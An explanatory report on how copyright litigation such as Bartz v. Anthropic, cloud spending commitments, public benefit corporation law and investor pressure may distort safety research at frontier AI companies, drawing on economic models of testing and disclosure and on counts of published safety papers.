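# How copyright lawsuits, cloud contracts and investors affect safety research at frontier AI companies

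## How frontier AI companies are funded and sued, and what would count as distortion

Frontier developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They also do much of the safety research on those models, meaning work to find, measure or reduce harm from them, and they largely decide how much of it the public sees. Pre-deployment research, done before a model is released, includes training it to act as its developer intends (alignment), testing it for dangerous abilities, and studying its inner workings (interpretability). Deployment-stage research concerns harm that arises when people use the released product.

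Either kind can produce results that cost the company money. A test may show that a model needs two more months of work, or that it recites copyrighted novels on request. People disagree about whether such costs change what the companies study and publish. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how the companies are funded and how copyright owners sue them.

### Paying for computing power

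Computing power is usually a frontier developer's largest expense. Training a model occupies many specialised chips for weeks or months, and answering customers' questions takes more chips. Investors cover part of the expense by buying shares. Cloud partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computing power from their data centres and often buy shares as well. Customers pay subscriptions or, if they are businesses building on the model, fees that rise with use.

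An AI developer's funding sources depend on each other. Developers reserve computing power long before they know what their next model will earn, often through a spending commitment, which is a contract to buy a stated amount from a cloud partner. Suppose a developer has promised to buy $10 billion of computing power a year (an invented figure) and a safety finding delays its next model by three months. It still owes $2.5 billion for those months, and the new model has earned nothing towards it. At Google DeepMind, the pressure comes instead from its parent company, Alphabet, which owns a cloud business and can pay from other profits.

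Lawsuits affect the same sums, because anyone who buys shares also takes on part of any future damages. In *Copyright in AI*, Shandro argues that the training-data cases could have "existential consequences" for developers and that investors must rethink how they value them. He is a partner in a law firm that sells this kind of assessment, so "existential" may be too strong, but an open claim of unknown size does make a company harder to price. This matters more as a company approaches a stock market listing. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of $965 billion, according to *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

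### What a public benefit corporation may and must weigh

Directors of an ordinary corporation in Delaware, the state whose law governs many large US companies, may consider employees or the public only so far as doing so serves the stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are instead public benefit corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, such a company is still for-profit but must name at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

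The directors may give up profit for safety, but it is harder to make them do so. The statute treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit, and those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, once the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's reported valuation, 2% comes to about $19 billion, so a listing would let far smaller investors sue. The company must also report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it must give the public a copy only if its charter or bylaws require it.

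A Delaware court first applied these rules to a change of control in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, which the law firm Cooley (2026) describes. MPower Financing, a student lender short of cash, accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that could raise their stake from about 25% to about 85% and let them name a majority of the board. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had not looked hard enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek the highest price in a sale of control. A board could use that freedom to refuse a high offer from a buyer who cared little about safety. In this case, however, the directors had given control to the company's lenders, and the plaintiffs never alleged that the directors had neglected the public benefit.

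OpenAI accepted stricter terms. In October 2025, it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit foundation, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained concessions (Fortune, 2025). Under the memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the company's directors must consider only its mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. OpenAI says the foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a product. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee's chair and at least one other foundation director must be off the company's board within a year.

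Critics disagree about how much this matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts 20 concessions and regards the mission-only rule as the most important. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The rule's scope is also uncertain. Releasing a dangerous model is plainly a safety issue, but the company might treat a decision not to publish a study of copied text as a legal one, and the directors could then take financial interests into account again.

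### How a training-data lawsuit works

A copyright owner who sues must show that she owns the work and that the defendant copied protected expression from it. Training involves a lot of copying. An engineer copies a book into a training set, and software strips out page numbers and headers, then turns the text into numbers the model can process. The trained model may also retain much of the text. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, by Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, divides the making and use of generative AI systems into eight stages and traces how copyright claims can arise along the way, from data collection to the text a user receives. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann decline to say who should be liable. They disclose industry ties, which are common in this field. Lee worked at Google DeepMind and Cooper at Microsoft Research, and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had all supported workshops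 run by the research centre that Lee and Cooper co-founded.

Developers usually argue fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the market for the work. The developer, as defendant, has the burden of proving fair use, so gaps in the evidence can hurt its case even though it might prefer to disclose little.

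In discovery, which comes before any trial, each side must hand over relevant documents and data and answer questions under oath. A developer may have to hand over lists of training data, test results, and messages between researchers. A court may keep the material under seal for a time, but judges quote from it in public rulings.

Legal privilege limits what the other side in a lawsuit can obtain. It protects confidential communication between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice and, less strongly, work prepared because of a lawsuit. It does not protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into an email does not make an engineering report privileged. An experiment that researchers run to improve a product is therefore generally open to discovery, while one that a lawyer commissions for the defence may not be. This gives a company that worries about its test results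 a reason to let lawyers direct the testing, even if the research suffers.

Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must also preserve relevant evidence and suspend any routine deletion that would destroy it. If electronic records are lost anyway, a federal judge can order steps to repair the harm. The judge can impose the most severe sanctions, such as telling jurors to presume the lost records were unfavourable, only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. Because the duty applies to existing records, it does not require a developer to run a test it has never run, though a judge may let the plaintiffs' experts run their own.

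A copyright owner who registered in time may choose statutory damages instead of proving her actual losses. The U.S. Code, in *17 U.S.C. § 504. Remedies for infringement*, sets them at $750 to $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A court can go down to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. Damages are counted per work, so a thousand copies of one novel lead to a single award. It is hard to predict where in the range an award will fall, and Samuelson and Wheatland complain that US law offers "scant guidance" on the point.

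What the company's staff knew can thus raise the maximum statutory damages fivefold, so internal documents carry unusual weight in copyright cases. A researcher's report on how much text a model has retained could help the plaintiffs show both that the company copied their work and that it knew.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest settlement so far came from a lawsuit that the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson filed against Anthropic in August 2024. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (June 2025). Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the pirated and scanned copies in a central library, meant to last "forever",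 and used parts of it to train its Claude models.

Alsup treated these as separate uses and put each through the four factors.

| Factor | Copies used for training | Bought books, scanned | Pirated library copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
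| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Outcome | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use; trial to follow |

The judge considered training "quintessentially transformative" and compared it to a reader learning to write. The pirated library, in his view, merely replaced books that Anthropic could have bought. Anthropic therefore faced a trial over its liability for acquiring and keeping the pirated books, but accounts of the case often confuse this with training and describe the later payment as the price of training on stolen books.

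The settlement eventually covered 482,460 works, far fewer than seven million, because the class included only books from two of the pirate collections that had an ISBN or Amazon number and a timely copyright registration. Statutory damages for that many works would be about $362 million at the minimum of $750 each, $14.5 billion at $30,000 each, and $72 billion at the maximum for wilful infringement. The two higher sums far exceeded Claude's annual revenue, which Alsup recorded as "over one billion dollars". A court might not have awarded so much, since judges have questioned whether vast statutory awards to a large class satisfy due process, and Anthropic had already asked an appeals court to undo the class.

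The parties agreed terms in late August 2025, with the trial due in December. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved them on 20 July 2026 in her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion, which is roughly $3,000 a work before costs and fees, or four times the ordinary minimum. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the works. Some 350 class members had opted out, keeping the right to sue alone, and the lawyers received $101.6 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Courthouse News reported that Anthropic pays in instalments, starting with $300 million soon after preliminary approval. PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026) gives 15 November 2026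 as the latest expected date for the first payments to owners.

Anthropic's deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said in NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026), "Training AI on books is fair use under copyright law." But one trial judge's ruling does not bind others, and dozens of similar suits are under way. Meta won a parallel case because the authors suing it had not produced evidence of harm to their market, so plaintiffs who do produce such evidence could still win.

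Alsup held both candid internal statements and missing records against Anthropic, which bears directly on research. He quoted chief executive Dario Amodei on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog", and staff who had grown "not so gung ho" about pirated books "for legal reasons". Anthropic had also handed over a spreadsheet of its training mixtures and then clawed it back. Alsup did not give the ground for the clawback, but wrote that any such gap in the record must count against Anthropic because it had the burden of proving fair use.

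The settlement also leaves some claims open. The authors gave up their claims over past copying, but kept every claim about what Claude has produced for users and about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. So a measurement of how often Claude reproduces a book could still matter in court.

### Memorization and regurgitation

A model memorizes training text or images when it retains them in a form that someone can reproduce. A product regurgitates text when it outputs, word for word or nearly so, something the model memorized or the product looked up while answering. A model can memorize a great deal while the product built on it regurgitates little, if software around the model blocks the copied passages.

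Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on this gap between what a model memorizes and what reaches users. He accepted for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorized books almost verbatim, and cited an exhibit according to which they "memorize[d] A LOT, like A LOT". This did not change the result, because filters stood between the model and the user, and the plaintiffs did not allege that any infringing text had got through. If it had, he wrote, they "would have a different case". Research on memorization can therefore help a defendant, because a developer that measures the problem and builds a good filter can present that work to a judge. Legal pressure does not necessarily reduce research on memorization, and may sometimes lead companies to fund it.

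Copyright is only one reason to study how models memorize training data. Data collected from the web contains names, addresses and medical details, and a model that can reproduce a novel may be able to reproduce those too. Computer code in the data can include passwords and access keys. If a developer trains a model further on a customer's confidential files, an outsider might be able to extract their contents by asking the right questions. The basic test in each case is to give the model the opening of a document from its training data and see whether it continues word for word. If fear of a copyright claim discouraged a developer from running that test, it would also harm the people whose private details are in the data, although they have no part in the dispute.

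### Where pressure can act, and what counts as distortion

A company can distort research at three points. It chooses which questions to fund, and may avoid an awkward one. It decides whether to measure and record an answer, or to fix the problem informally and leave no report. And it decides whether to publish, usually through publication review, an internal procedure that determines whether and when researchers may release their work. A question nobody asked shows up, if at all, as a topic with little published research. A recorded result that the company withheld may surface in discovery or in a former employee's account. A measurement nobody took leaves almost no trace, which is a problem because the law of evidence gives a worried company the clearest reason to distort research at that point.

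Distortion is a difference between the safety research a company does or publishes and what it would do or publish if it ignored the effect on lawsuits, revenue and partners. A skewed choice of subjects can distort research even if every published paper is sound. A manager who asks only whether a study will help the next release distorts research in this sense, even without a bad motive. Distortion can also lead to more research, as when a developer studies memorization to defend itself. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without these concerns, so one has to infer it, and other explanations often fit the same facts.

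Take a developer that measures how much training text its model reproduces and does not publish the result. Fear of a lawsuit would explain the silence. So might these:

- **Secrecy towards competitors.** The result would reveal what data the company used, and rivals could copy the recipe.
- **Danger of misuse.** A paper that explains how to make a model give up its training text also instructs people who want to extract private details. The concern is stronger still for research on biological weapons or hacking.
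- **Security.** Details of the tests could expose weak points in the company's filters or internal systems.
- **User privacy.** A study of real outputs draws on people's conversations. OpenAI gives this reason for limiting access to its ChatGPT logs in the lawsuit brought by the New York Times, where the newspapers accuse it of hiding evidence.
- **Researchers' own interests.** Many scientists would rather study how a model reasons than audit a product for copied paragraphs, and the prestige of the field may push them the same way. Nobody in management need have forbidden anything.

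Some of these explanations are easier to test than others. Concerns about misuse and security explain withholding a method much better than they explain withholding a single percentage. User privacy cannot explain why a company doesn't report a test on public-domain books. Researchers' tastes could explain why a subject attracts few papers, but not why a finished paper goes unpublished.

Secrecy towards competitors is the hardest to separate because it is itself commercial. It protects revenue, and on a strict reading of the definition it is also a source of distortion. But it works differently from fear of a lawsuit or a duty to a partner. A company that worries only about rivals still has good reason to run the test and keep good records, and it can show them to a government evaluator who promises confidentiality. If it fears a lawsuit, it has reason to avoid creating the record, and to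 avoid the evaluator too, since sharing a privileged document with an outsider can forfeit the privilege. If a contract gives a partner a say over what the developer discloses, the developer may have to withhold a result it would gladly publish.

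## What economic theory predicts about testing and disclosure

A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to measure a problem with its product, but it may need the measurement to fix it. Economists have modelled this choice for ordinary goods such as drugs and cars, whose makers can pay to learn how dangerous a product is and then decide whether to tell customers. The models leave out much that matters to a frontier developer, but they identify the conditions under which a company would test and publish voluntarily, so we can check whether those conditions hold in AI.

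### When silence counts as bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, writing separately in 1981, argued that a seller who knows how good its product is will usually end up telling buyers. Suppose five companies have each tested a product and found expected harms to a customer of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If all five keep quiet, customers assume the average, which is 3. The companies at 1 and 2 lose sales as a result, so they publish. The silent companies now average 4, so the company at 3 publishes, and then the company at 4 does for the same reason. Only the company at 5 stays silent, and customers can infer that its product is the most harmful. Economists call this unravelling.

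Customers can push a company to publish a test result only if they know it has one, can trust a published figure, notice when one is missing, and buy less as a consequence. Publishing must also do the company no harm beyond the sales lost to a bad figure. That last condition often fails for frontier developers, since a published result may give a competitor useful information or a plaintiff evidence. The person harmed may also not be a customer. A novelist who doesn't subscribe can't cancel when a model reproduces her book, and most subscribers won't cancel on her behalf.

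*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines what happens when customers can't tell whether a silent company has tested. If the five tested companies are joined by five that never tested, whose products are equally varied and also average 3, customers will expect a harm of about 3.4 from any silent company. The tested companies at 4 and 5 stay silent because disclosure would reveal a greater harm than that. The untested companies lose sales because customers think their products are worse than they are on average. They can't easily prove that they haven't tested, since a private auditor has no reliable way to certify that a company does not know something. A court can come closer because it can compel testimony under oath.

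As testing becomes more common, companies can hide less by staying silent. If ten products had been tested, two at each level of harm, and only one had not, customers would expect a silent company's product to have a harm of about 4.3, so both companies at 4 would publish their results. Frontier developers have published policies that commit them to test for dangerous capabilities, so a missing result from those tests is easy to notice. It is much harder for outsiders to tell whether a developer has measured how often its product reproduces text from novels.

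### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell show that requiring companies to disclose whatever they find can discourage them from looking, because they would have to publish any bad news.

A small version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how. A product costs nothing to make and harms each customer by either 0 or 4, with equal probability. At price *p*, the company sells 10 − *p* − *h* units, where *h* is the harm that customers expect. Its most profitable price is (10 − *h*)/2, which gives a profit of (10 − *h*)²/4. A test reveals the true harm. Suppose that half the companies find testing cheap enough to do when disclosure is voluntary.

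| | Disclosure compulsory | Disclosure voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Profit without a test | 16 | 13.4 |
| Profit if the test finds no harm | 25 | 25 |
| Profit if the test finds harm of 4 | 9 | 13.4 |
| Average profit after a test | 17 | 19.2 |
| Value of the test to the company | 1 | 5.8 |

When disclosure is compulsory, customers know that a company that reports no result has not tested, and they expect the average harm of 2. The test is worth only 1 to the company, which gains by setting a better price once it knows the harm. When disclosure is voluntary, customers suspect that a company that reports no result may be hiding a bad one, and they expect a harm of about 2.7. The test is then worth almost six times as much, because the company can hide a bad result or publish a good one to remove that suspicion.

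Society is best off if people buy the product only when its benefit to them exceeds its cost and harm. With demand of this simple kind, Polinsky and Shavell prove that the result of a test is worth twice as much to society as to a company that must disclose it, so 2 in this example. A company required to disclose would therefore not run a test that costs 1.5, even though the test would be worth running for society. Under voluntary disclosure, companies would run tests costing up to 5.8, mostly to escape suspicion, and customers would never hear the bad results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better, and they found no simple condition that determines which.

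Compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could also dictate what companies test. Regulators do this to a limited extent. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to flames but not for poisonous smoke. A company under such rules has to learn the results of the required tests, but it can remain ignorant of anything they don't cover.

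Discovery in a lawsuit resembles a duty to disclose, except that the information goes to the company's opponents. The model therefore suggests that a company will test less on subjects where a lawsuit is under way or likely, unless it can shield the results from discovery or needs them for its defence.

### Liability and the incentive to learn about risk

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked whether the threat of damages leads people to find out about the risks they create. The answer depends on whether the rule is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, or negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the law requires.

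*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) reports Shavell's 1992 finding that strict liability leads companies to learn as much about their risks as society would want. Companies pay for the harm whether or not they knew of the risk, so they benefit from learning how to avoid it. Under negligence, the result depends on whether a court considers only the care a company took or also whether it should have investigated. In another 1992 paper, Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can even encourage too much investigation, because a company avoids liability if it learns what care the law requires and takes that care.

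These results assume that a company's knowledge does not in itself increase the damages for a given harm. That assumption does not hold under US copyright law, which allows higher awards for wilful infringement. A developer that measures how much text its model has retained may reduce the copying, but may also face higher damages for the copying that remains.

Insurance can further weaken the incentive to investigate risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that a company may prefer not to know how dangerous its activity is, even if finding out is free. Without that information, it can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may pay less if the activity proves safe or more if it proves dangerous. A risk-averse company may dislike that gamble more than it values the chance to take better precautions. The effect is limited because insurers often reset premiums each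 year based on past claims. It also applies only to losses that a developer can insure, and a settlement as large as Anthropic's may exceed the cover available.

### A worked example

Suppose that a test costs 1 and has a probability of 0.2 of finding a fault. Fixing the fault saves the company 20 in refunds, repairs and lost customers. A finding also adds an expected liability of *L*, which combines the chance that it reaches a court with the extra damages if it does. A 10% chance of paying an extra 150, for instance, makes *L* equal to 15. The test is then worth

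0.2(20 − *L*) − 1.

With no legal risk, the test is worth 3 to the company, which runs it. That value falls to zero when *L* reaches 15, and beyond that the company stops testing, even though the expected saving of 4 still exceeds the cost of 1. The extra damages would only have moved money from the company to the plaintiffs, so society loses a test worth at least 3. Once *L* exceeds 20, the company would refuse even a free test.

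Legal risk is most likely to deter speculative tests. If the probability of finding a fault were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the test would barely cover its cost even without legal risk, and the slightest liability would make it not worth running. Much safety research is speculative because researchers look for problems that may not exist.

The company's decision also depends on its liability if it doesn't test. If failing to test carries an expected liability of 1, the company tests as long as 0.2(20 − *L*) − 1 is greater than −1, so the threshold for *L* rises from 15 to 20.

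Negligence law can create such a liability. *law and economics*, a teaching page hosted at Harvard, describes a case about a barge that broke loose, in which Judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If the fault in the example would cost outsiders 20 and the company could fix it cheaply, a test costing 1 guards against an expected loss of 4, so a company that skipped the test would be negligent.

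Copyright law imposes no general duty to test, but staying ignorant still carries some legal risk. US courts can treat a defendant who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. Gaps in the record can also count against the developer, as they did against Anthropic. A test that finds nothing can help the company in court, as evidence that its filters work. If this saves the company 1, the original threshold rises from 15 to 19.

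If lawyers direct the test and privilege keeps the finding out of court, *L* falls to zero, the test is worth 3 again, and the company runs it. But publishing the finding would forfeit the privilege and bring *L* back. The company would therefore tend to publish clean results and withhold the faults, so its products would look safer in the published research than they are. In practice, privilege is rarely so complete. Legislators have dealt with a similar problem in aviation and medicine by giving some safety reports separate legal protection.

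Whether the developer runs the test depends on *L*, and the example doesn't establish whether *L* is 2 or 200. Legal risk barely affects the decision if *L* is 2, but the developer won't run the test if it is 200. Statutory damages for a single work can vary by a factor of 200, and the parties may also dispute how many works to count. A developer's lawyers may have an estimate of *L*, but outsiders can infer one only from what the company does.

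### Effort moves to what managers can measure

The models so far treat a company as a single person weighing costs. In a real company, managers reward researchers for some kinds of work more than others, and this can skew research even if nobody is thinking about lawsuits. In a 1991 model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, an employee divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Because the employee's attention is limited, a stronger reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. The usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who drills pupils for the test and neglects other teaching.

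A safety team with ten weeks to spend faces the same choice. Suppose each week of pre-release testing earns the team 3 units of credit, because managers can see the model ship sooner. A week spent auditing the released product for copied text may be just as useful, but it earns only 1, because its main benefit is preventing a lawsuit that managers never see. If both kinds of work are equally tiring and the team cares only about credit, it will spend all ten weeks on pre-release testing. Delaney and colleagues use a broader analysis of companies' incentives to judge which safety topics are likely to be neglected.

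Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about two tasks but can measure only one may do better to pay a flat salary than to offer a bonus for the measurable task. It can also give the tasks to different people. A developer that wanted more audits of released products could set up a separate team whose budget and promotions did not depend on release dates.

The argument depends on tasks competing for effort, but safety work sometimes helps the product directly. Removing duplicate documents from the training data reduces memorization and also saves computing power, so a manager who rewards efficiency may get some memorization research as well. Researchers may also do unrewarded work because they think it matters, which the 1991 model allows for. Many people went into safety research because they worry about harm from AI, so they are probably less influenced by rewards than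 the team in the example.

### Safety techniques that lower legal costs

The liability models predict too little research on awkward questions, whereas *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) predicts plenty of safety research, but of a kind that suits the company's legal position. The paper argues that companies develop and promote techniques for privacy, fairness and safety partly because these reduce their legal burdens. The idea comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described how the designers of file-sharing networks wrote software to get around copyright law.

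Some techniques help a company avoid existing rules. In federated learning, for example, users' devices do part of the training and send back only changes to the model, so the company never collects the underlying data. This can protect users. But Google told the European Union in 2021 that such techniques would make it hard to give regulators the direct access to datasets that a draft of the AI Act required. Federated learning may also make it harder for copyright owners to trace their work.

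Developers often generate synthetic data with another AI model. They can then train on it without asking the creators of the original material for consent, which critics call "copyright laundering". Yew and Judge cite Adobe, which promotes its image generator Firefly as safe from infringement claims, although Firefly's training data included images from Midjourney, a model trained on real pictures.

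Other techniques may also help companies influence future rules. Developers present safety evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments but too immature for binding law. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote about a Californian bill that the immaturity of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies fund research to improve the evaluations, the research lends authority to the voluntary commitments, and legislators wait for the science to mature. They similarly argue that when alignment methods use one AI model to supervise another and no person checks the outputs, it becomes harder to say who is responsible if something goes wrong.

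The argument is better at showing that a technique serves two purposes than at showing which purpose led the company to adopt it. Yew and Judge say they do not claim that the techniques fail to protect anyone. A developer that sincerely believed evaluations were immature would fund research on them and oppose detailed rules, just as a cynical one would. Stronger evidence of motive would come from seeing which technique a company chooses when two protect people equally well but only one reduces its legal costs. Another test is whether a company's spending on a technique rises and falls with the legal threat.

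The two accounts are compatible and may both apply to copied text. A filter that blocks long quotations helps the developer in court, but a study of how much text the model still retains may help the other side. Both accounts therefore predict that developers will fund filters more readily than such studies, even though a study may be the only way to find out what the filter misses.

### Reputation and customers' demands

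A company that cares about its reputation has a reason to publish bad news before someone else does. Suppose a hidden finding has a 25% chance of leaking, and a leak would do 40 units of damage to public trust in the company. Hiding the finding then does 10 units of damage on average, so the company does better to publish if the legal and commercial losses from publishing are below 10. But it could also avoid the risk of a leak by never running the test. Concern for reputation encourages testing only if the public blames companies for not testing, and the public is more likely to hear about a buried report than about a test nobody ran. Yew and Judge add that companies can protect their reputations through selective framing, which favours safety work that looks good to outsiders.

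Large business customers can demand more information from a developer than the public can. A bank that offers its clients a chatbot will bear some of the blame for the chatbot's mistakes, so it can make test results a condition of the contract. The bank may accept the results in confidence, in which case the developer runs the tests but publishes nothing. If the developer promised to cover the bank's copyright losses, the bank would have less reason to demand the results. Polinsky and Shavell find the same effect under strict liability, where customers who expect full compensation no longer care how risky the product is. The developer would still want to know the risk, since it would be paying for the losses.

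Privacy may be a more dependable source of pressure than copyright. A hospital that lets a developer train a model on its records will want proof that nobody can extract them, and money cannot fully make up for a leak of patients' details. The developer would have to run the same kind of test that reveals memorized novels, though it could satisfy the hospital by testing only for the hospital's records.

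## What counts of published papers show

The economic models predict that companies will favour research that helps their products and neglect research that might help a plaintiff. Counting published papers is one way to check. Some topics attract few papers from anyone, so a low count from companies means little until it is compared with the count from universities. University researchers study many of the same AI models but do not sell them, and copyright owners are not suing universities over training data.

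### Counting 9,439 papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer" in the title or abstract. OpenAlex has no papers by Anthropic, so they also gathered papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. They found 9,439 papers on generative AI in total.

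To find the safety papers, the researchers first kept the roughly half that contained a word such as "bias", "privacy", "alignment" or "testing". A language model then read the titles and abstracts of those papers and rejected about two-thirds, leaving 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies. The model assigned each paper to one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, interpretability and transparency, privacy and security, ethics and bias, policy and governance, the safety of AI agents, and post-deployment risks such as addictive or manipulative products.

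Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for papers with authors from several institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers, 255 of them (about 17%) on safety, and the universities published 3,578, with 438 (about 12%) on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each also received more citations for their safety papers than any of the six universities did.

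Over the five years, the companies' work on alignment and testing grew quickly, while research on ethics and bias came to be done mostly at universities. Research on policy and post-deployment risks stayed limited, and the companies published little on the safety of agents even as they began selling them. Total publications fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which Strauss and colleagues think may have been withholding papers from competitors. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington also published noticeably less, so part of the fall may be unrelated to company policy.

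### Where the 96% figure comes from

*We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers* (2025), the AI Disclosures Project's summary for general readers, says that 96% of the companies' safety research covers only pre-deployment concerns such as alignment, benchmarking and interpretability. It says that only the remaining 4% deals with risks that may surface once people use the product, such as persuasion, misinformation, medical or financial harm, and copyright liability. The figures in the researchers' own paper don't support this.

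The 4% comes from a separate keyword search of all the papers on generative AI, including those unrelated to safety. The keywords, such as "hospital" and "clinician" for medicine, covered eight areas of risk and matched 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers. The other 96% therefore includes papers on topics such as making a model run faster. The same search matched 217 of the universities' 3,578 papers, or 6%, so the gap between companies and universities is much smaller than the gap between 96% and 4%.

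The share of safety papers that concerned these areas can only be estimated roughly, because the paper combines companies and universities when it gives the percentage of matches in each area that also counted as safety research. Those percentages range from 18% in finance to 94% in copyright. If they hold for each group separately, about 32 of the companies' 255 safety papers (12%) concerned these areas, compared with about 82 of the universities' 438 (19%). The companies' estimated share is three times the published figure but still below the universities' share.

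Papers outside the eight areas can also address concerns that arise after deployment. Strauss and colleagues used two AI models to sort the testing papers, and the models classified between 15% and 35% as dealing substantively with products in use. The single-category rule hides more of this work. Several papers on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, were classified under alignment, although sycophancy affects users of released products.

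### Which topics account for the difference

The table shows the number of papers in each area and that area's share of everything the group published on generative AI. The shares by area are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Area | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including hallucination and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
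| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and related behaviour | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All eight | 67 (4.4%) | 217 (6.1%) |

The areas add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because a few papers matched more than one.

The companies would have needed about 26 more papers in just over five years to match the universities' rate. The gaps in medicine and misinformation add up to more than that. Stanford, New York University and Washington have medical schools, whose staff have patients and clinicians to study, so commercial reasons aren't needed to explain the gap in medicine. The companies published on misinformation at a third of the universities' rate, which is harder to explain without commercial reasons because they can see how people misuse their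 products.

The companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate. Strauss and colleagues list hallucinations and coding errors among the business liabilities that companies neglect, and lawyers have already embarrassed themselves in court by using citations that a chatbot invented. If legal risk alone suppressed research, the companies should publish little on accuracy too. But customers also complain about wrong answers, and a more accurate model sells better, so the pattern fits the prediction that companies put effort into research that improves the product.

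The count is nearly useless for copyright. Two company papers and three university papers are too few to compare, and at face value they give the companies the slightly higher rate. The search was also narrow. It used phrases such as "copyright law", "dataset licensing" and "data attribution", and its listed terms do not include "memorization". Google researchers published several widely cited papers on memorization in these years, mostly presenting it as a privacy problem, and the search would probably have missed them.

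The comparison with universities could also understate distortion. To study how people use a chatbot, a researcher needs logs, incident reports or records of what the filters blocked, and only the company has them. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders have to rely on press reports and a few released collections of chats. If companies avoid a topic and also keep the data to themselves, both groups will publish little on it, and the difference between them will be small. That may be why neither group published anything on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

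### An earlier count at three developers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked more closely at a smaller set, 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI dated January 2022 to July 2024. They wanted to know which kinds of safety research the companies would leave to governments and charities, so that funders could avoid paying for work the companies would do anyway. They included a paper if it appeared on the company's website or its first author worked there. They read the titles and abstracts themselves and used a language model as a check.

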